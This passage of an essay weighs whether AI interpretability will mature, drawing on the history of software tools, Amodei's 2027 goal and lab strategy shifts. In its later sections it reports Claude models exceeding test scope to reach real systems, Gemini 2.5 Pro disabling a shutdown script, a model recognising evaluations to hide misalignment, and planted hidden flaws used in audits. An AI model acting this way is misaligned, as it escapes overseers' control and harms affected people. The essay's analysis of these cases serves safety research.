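Guest and colleagues are writing about minds, and trained networks don't fit neatly into their division because people designed the architecture but not the weights. Their definition of the task also fits interpretability badly. They define reverse engineering a computer as building another one that behaves the same, which anyone with a network's weights can do by copying a file. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network produces its behaviour, and they can check a proposed answer against the network's internals.

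Researchers studying neural networks also have clues, although no designer left them. They can use training data and earlier copies of a network, as Thompson and Layzell used records of the evolutionary search that produced their circuit.

Nanda and colleagues explained a network that nobody had designed in detail and tested the explanation by changing the network. Guest and colleagues would presumably call this ordinary science, in which researchers propose and test a theory, rather than reverse engineering. To that extent the disagreement is about terminology. But the argument about hints is stronger for a large language model than for a small network with a known task, because researchers don't know whether the large model has modules or, if it does, where their boundaries are.

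### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that nobody designed the algorithms in a trained network, but they conjecture that humans can understand the learned algorithms that let a network generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

Their case starts from the regularities in the world, which also appear in training data taken from it. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some of these regularities, each of which a short description can capture. A network that has memorised random data has learned no comparable regularities.

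The RASP experiments fit this reasoning fairly well, since decompilation worked on most of the tasks where the networks generalised and on none of the others. The five tasks where it failed despite good generalisation could be counterexamples to the principle, or the method might not suit them. No failed attempt can refute the principle outright, because a better tool might still succeed.

A short description of a network is also not necessarily understandable. A description a thousand times shorter than a network of 100 billion weights would still contain 100 million numbers. The regularities might be real but too numerous, or too unfamiliar, for anyone to understand.

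Even if the principle is true, it covers only the algorithms that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that models also memorise answers and may use collections of faulty rules of thumb. Similarly, the program for the most frequent letter left out the network's mistakes.

The principle is a reasonable working assumption for researchers, who have little to lose by looking for explanations that might exist. But it can't support a forecast, because it assumes what the forecast needs to show.

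### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation might exist but take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem mathematically for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of every transformer.

Researchers may want to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a network's answer to one input without the rest. They can test one set quickly by switching off the other neurons and running the network, but 300 neurons can form more than 10⁹⁰ sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always solved it could therefore be used to solve thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and logic that have no known fast solution.

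Finding the smallest set that gives the right answer on every input is even harder, because testing just one set can mean considering all the inputs. Many of these problems remain hard even when the network has only a few layers. For some, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size unless all those other puzzles have fast methods too.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier questions. Suppose that researchers will accept any working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. They can find one as follows:

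1. They put the network's neurons in any order and plan to remove them one by one. The complete network works, and a network with no neurons left doesn't.
2. They test the network with the first half removed. If it still works, the breakdown comes later in the order. If it doesn't, there is a breakdown earlier.
3. They halve the remaining range again and again until they reach a neuron whose removal stops the network from working. The neurons left just before that removal are the circuit.

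For 512 neurons this takes only nine tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, because only one of its neurons is certain to matter.

These hardness results concern the worst case. A computer can solve an NP-hard problem given enough time, but because of the halting problem, no amount of time is enough to separate instructions from data in every program. (Rice's theorem does not impose such a limit on a network that accepts inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle try them all.) Yet the best disassemblers get more than 99.9% of instructions right on ordinary Linux programs, because compilers produce regular code and most of the very difficult binaries were made that way on purpose.

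Adolfi and colleagues write that their results should not paralyse efforts to interpret networks. Researchers already use faster methods that give up the guarantee. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, CircuitLasso, which infers the connections from recorded activations instead of changing the parts and observing the effect. Doubling the number of places examined in a model roughly quadruples CircuitLasso's work, but it squares the number of sets an exhaustive search must try. Because CircuitLasso relies on recordings, researchers still need to intervene on the model to check that the connections it finds affect the model's behaviour.

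The comparison with disassembly shows that hardness alone doesn't make interpretability hopeless, but not that circuits will be easy to find. Disassemblers succeed because compiled programs have regular patterns that the tools' developers learned to recognise, and nobody has shown that large trained networks have similarly helpful patterns. Pang and colleagues had ground truth for testing disassemblers, but researchers have none for a language model, so a fast method may return the wrong circuit without anyone noticing.

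## Forecasts drawn from the comparison

If neural networks meet enough of these conditions, the history of software offers some intervals for estimating when mature tools will arrive. Gill published his checking routines in 1951, and programmers at MIT had DDT ten years later. Decompilers took 47 years to get from D-Neliac in 1960 to Hex-Rays in 2007.

### Dates from the software record

To turn an interval into a date, a forecaster has to decide when the equivalent work on networks began. The starting point could be 2015, when researchers introduced feature visualisation, which makes pictures of what activates a neuron. It could also be 2020, when *Zoom In* described circuits, or 2025, when Anthropic published circuit tracing.

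| Software interval | Years | Start in 2015 | Start in 2020 | Start in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill's routines (1951) to DDT (1961) | 10 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| gprof (1982) to Coz (2015) | 33 | 2048 | 2053 | 2058 |
| D-Neliac (1960) to Hex-Rays (2007) | 47 | 2062 | 2067 | 2072 |

The dates span 47 years, and other endpoints would widen that range. If debuggers matured only when programmers could replay a failed run with a tool like rr, described in 2016, the first interval grows from 10 years to 65. DDT's date is also a debatable endpoint, because eight years later Kocher still found few if any systems with a full set of such tools.

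The earliest date in the table has already passed, and people could disagree about whether its forecast came true. With circuit tracing, researchers can change a computation partway through, as DDT's users could, but they have to work out for themselves what to call its parts, whereas DDT's users got names from the assembler.

The three intervals average 30 years. The usual small-sample formula gives a 95% margin of error of 46 years either way, but it applies only to random samples. This sample is not random, because all three intervals end with a tool that worked. Tools that never matured have no interval to count, and leaving them out makes success look more certain than it was.

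### Faster work on a moving target

Calendar years are also a poor measure of the work, because AI may now do some of it. Suppose AI makes part of a 47-year job ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part is half the job, the total falls to about 26 years (23.5 + 2.35). If it is four fifths, the total falls to about 13 years (9.4 + 3.8). Speeding up the same half even more would help little, since the job would still take 23.5 years if AI did that half instantly.

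Checking explanations of a language model may remain slow. Without an automatic test like the one for matching decompilation, agents might produce explanations much faster than anyone could tell which were right.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much AI already speeds up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this question at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk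 of catastrophe was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of models' ability to automate research have saturated, with scores now too high to tell models apart.

AI progress could also lengthen the interval, because the networks keep changing. Suppose that today's tools can fully explain only models 100 times smaller than the largest, and that the size they can handle triples every year. If the largest models stopped growing, the tools would catch up in a little over four years. If the largest models doubled in size every year, catching up would take more than eleven years, and if they tripled, the tools would never catch up. These growth rates are invented to illustrate that a forecast needs an assumption about the models as well as the tools.

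Newer models are harder to explain partly because they are larger, but also because they reason at length before they answer, use other software and work through tasks over many turns. A researcher may have to explain a long series of computations instead of one answer. Decompilers had a similar but milder problem when optimising compilers made binaries harder to read. But changes to a model can also help researchers. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements meant to help it learn, its last layer became much easier to interpret.

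### Amodei's goal for 2027

The best-known dated forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal was more ambitious than his prediction, a strong bet that within 5–10 years (by 2030–2035) interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

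Neither date comes from the history of software. Amodei contrasts AI with ordinary programs, in which a character speaks a line of dialogue because somebody programmed it to, and compares the tool he hopes for to an MRI scan. He was optimistic because researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun to trace circuits, neither of which had been possible a year earlier. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features were at most about 3% of the total.

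He also mentions an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out that the teams had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

Amodei called the situation a race because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If interpretability took the full five years of his more optimistic estimate, it would arrive at least three years after such systems. He hoped that export controls on computer chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but by his own dates that might not be enough.

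### How the goal stands in December 2026

The "by 2027" deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether it means the beginning or the end of that year. The goal is also hard to score, because measuring whether tools detect "most" problems requires knowing how many there are, and researchers know that only when they have planted the problems themselves. Audits have found planted flaws in a few models, but nobody knows how closely those flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

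The nearest thing to an independent check is METR's October 2026 review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

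This is strong evidence that the goal had not been met by the summer. If Anthropic had had tools that reliably detected most problems, the reviewers could have relied on what those tools found rather than on the models being too weak to do great damage. This reassurance will also weaken as models improve, even if the tools stay as good as they are now. However, the review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

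Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misbehaviour limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than expected. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

Incidents during the year show how problems actually came to light. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found three cases by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found the fourth case, which dated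 from January, while preparing material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

A further case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

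In these cases people learned of the problem from what the models did. The four earlier incidents are a weak test of the 2027 goal, since a tool that reads activations can't be expected to detect that someone has misconfigured a network connection. The British case is a more direct test, because a reliable detector should have warned that the model was willing to exceed its instructions. Interpretability researchers helped investigate afterwards, but explaining a known incident is easier than finding an unknown flaw, just as a debugger is most useful once a program has failed.

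### The case that the search is misguided

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expect the search for mechanisms to fail. Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), appeared a month after Amodei's essay and compares networks with weather, living things and minds rather than with software. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise start with patterns of activity across many neurons. They add that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that the parts matter less than their organisation.

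Their second argument concerns compression. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, which are often the dangerous ones.

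The first half of this argument would also imply that programmers can't understand an operating system, since nobody can summarise one in a paragraph. They understand it by looking up the part they need, and Votipka's experts never read more than 50 lines in full detail. A large network can also use a simple method. Nanda's had about 226,000 weights and added numbers with a few formulas. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, as the decompiled program for the most frequent letter showed.

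Hendrycks and Hiscott's third argument is that the field has a poor record. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, often produced strange pictures that nobody could interpret. In 2020, researchers showed that some saliency maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that did one task, but those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders then did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume the approach will not work out.

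This was a reasonable reading in May 2025, though it treated partial explanations as failures. The case has since weakened. For instance, a tool that put activations into words helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switch languages. The tool was useful even though it left most of the model unexplained, and it arguably belongs to the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. They also suggest that Amodei's comparison supports them, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

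### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team would now work on specific safety problems and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which researchers can test on today's models in place of problems they expect in later ones. One such task is finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

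The team was disappointed by progress, including its own, and listed several obstacles. Autoencoders still left large errors. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the removed part did. Models designed to be readable remained too expensive at the size of leading ones. These reasons come from experience with networks, not from the history of debuggers or decompilers.

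One of the DeepMind team's main examples is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the activations while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This simple method worked as well as anything based on autoencoders. The subtracted direction might also have contained something that encouraged bad behaviour, though the DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

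Sometimes the team did not need to look inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion over which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model never disabled the script.

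The team also regretted how it had judged its earlier work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that in the first half of 2024 the team had mostly tried to improve how well autoencoders reproduced activations, and had learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more once it used them for tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Parnin and Orso's experiment with ranked lists had exposed a similar weakness in debugging research.

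In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team conceded that this might be true and that its members disagreed about it, but still thought too many researchers in the field were following their curiosity and too few were checking whether their findings were useful.

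Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Developers often check models by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Tools that inspect activations could detect some of what the text leaves out. After the year's incidents, Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had misbehaved. These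 needs exist however long it takes to understand models fully. The new work is also closer than the old plan to Amodei's goal of detecting problems.

### Two arguments for aiming higher

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, thinks researchers have been too quick to give up on fully understanding neural networks. He compares the problem to debugging software. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values, and learn only a little from each attempt. When they switch to a debugger, they may suddenly see that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a similar benefit from understanding networks, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. He also compares fixes that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works, without knowing when it will break again.

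These comparisons show why full understanding would be valuable, but give no reason to expect it. Gao's case for expecting it rests on measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that this comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. He also says that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. One of his next targets is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which was tiny by today's standards.

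Cammarata gives no date but is optimistic for a different reason, Goodfire's evidence that most neurons have understandable functions. Cammarata calls the retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood, and reports similar findings about neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If these findings hold up, researchers could shorten the interval by skipping autoencoders and having AI agents run many experiments directly on neurons.

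The argument does not depend on software either, though the comparison would be stronger if networks turned out to have parts with separate meanings. The argument has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when the company discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. This interest shows that someone thinks the work may be valuable, but it is not evidence that the explanations are correct.

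### Impossible, or only too slow?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". The DeepMind team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and gives substantial weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most tasks within two to five years. With those expectations, the team would change course even if full understanding were certain to arrive in 2050, so its change of course does not show that it has found full understanding to be impossible.

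A rough calculation shows how little the change of strategy can settle. Suppose that someone starts out thinking three possibilities equally likely, and guesses how probable a change of course would be under each:

| Full understanding is | Chance of a change of course | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 90% | 47% |
| Possible, but only after decades | 80% | 42% |
| Possible within a few years | 20% | 11% |

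The last column divides each chance by the sum of all three. The news makes quick success much less likely, but it does little to distinguish between the first two possibilities. Different guesses would change the figures, though the first two rows will stay close together as long as the team would probably have changed course in either case. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment.

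The distinction can also blur in practice. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance, and researchers have made little progress on these rules. If Halstead's estimate for decompilers also applied to networks, a team that explained half of a network in one year would need about 500 years to explain 99.9% of it, so nobody would finish even though each step was possible.

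One of Gao's critics argued that full understanding is out of reach for a more basic reason, which is that a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. This is a good argument against certainty, but an incomplete understanding could still be far more reliable than what researchers have now. The critic doubted that this would count as ambitious.

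Some people working on decompilation lowered their aims, but others later reached the original goal. In 2007, Guilfanov did not aim for output that could be recompiled, but by 2026 agents were producing such output for commercial games. The agents could measure their progress function by function, while researchers trying to understand a neural network completely have no comparable way to tell how much is left.
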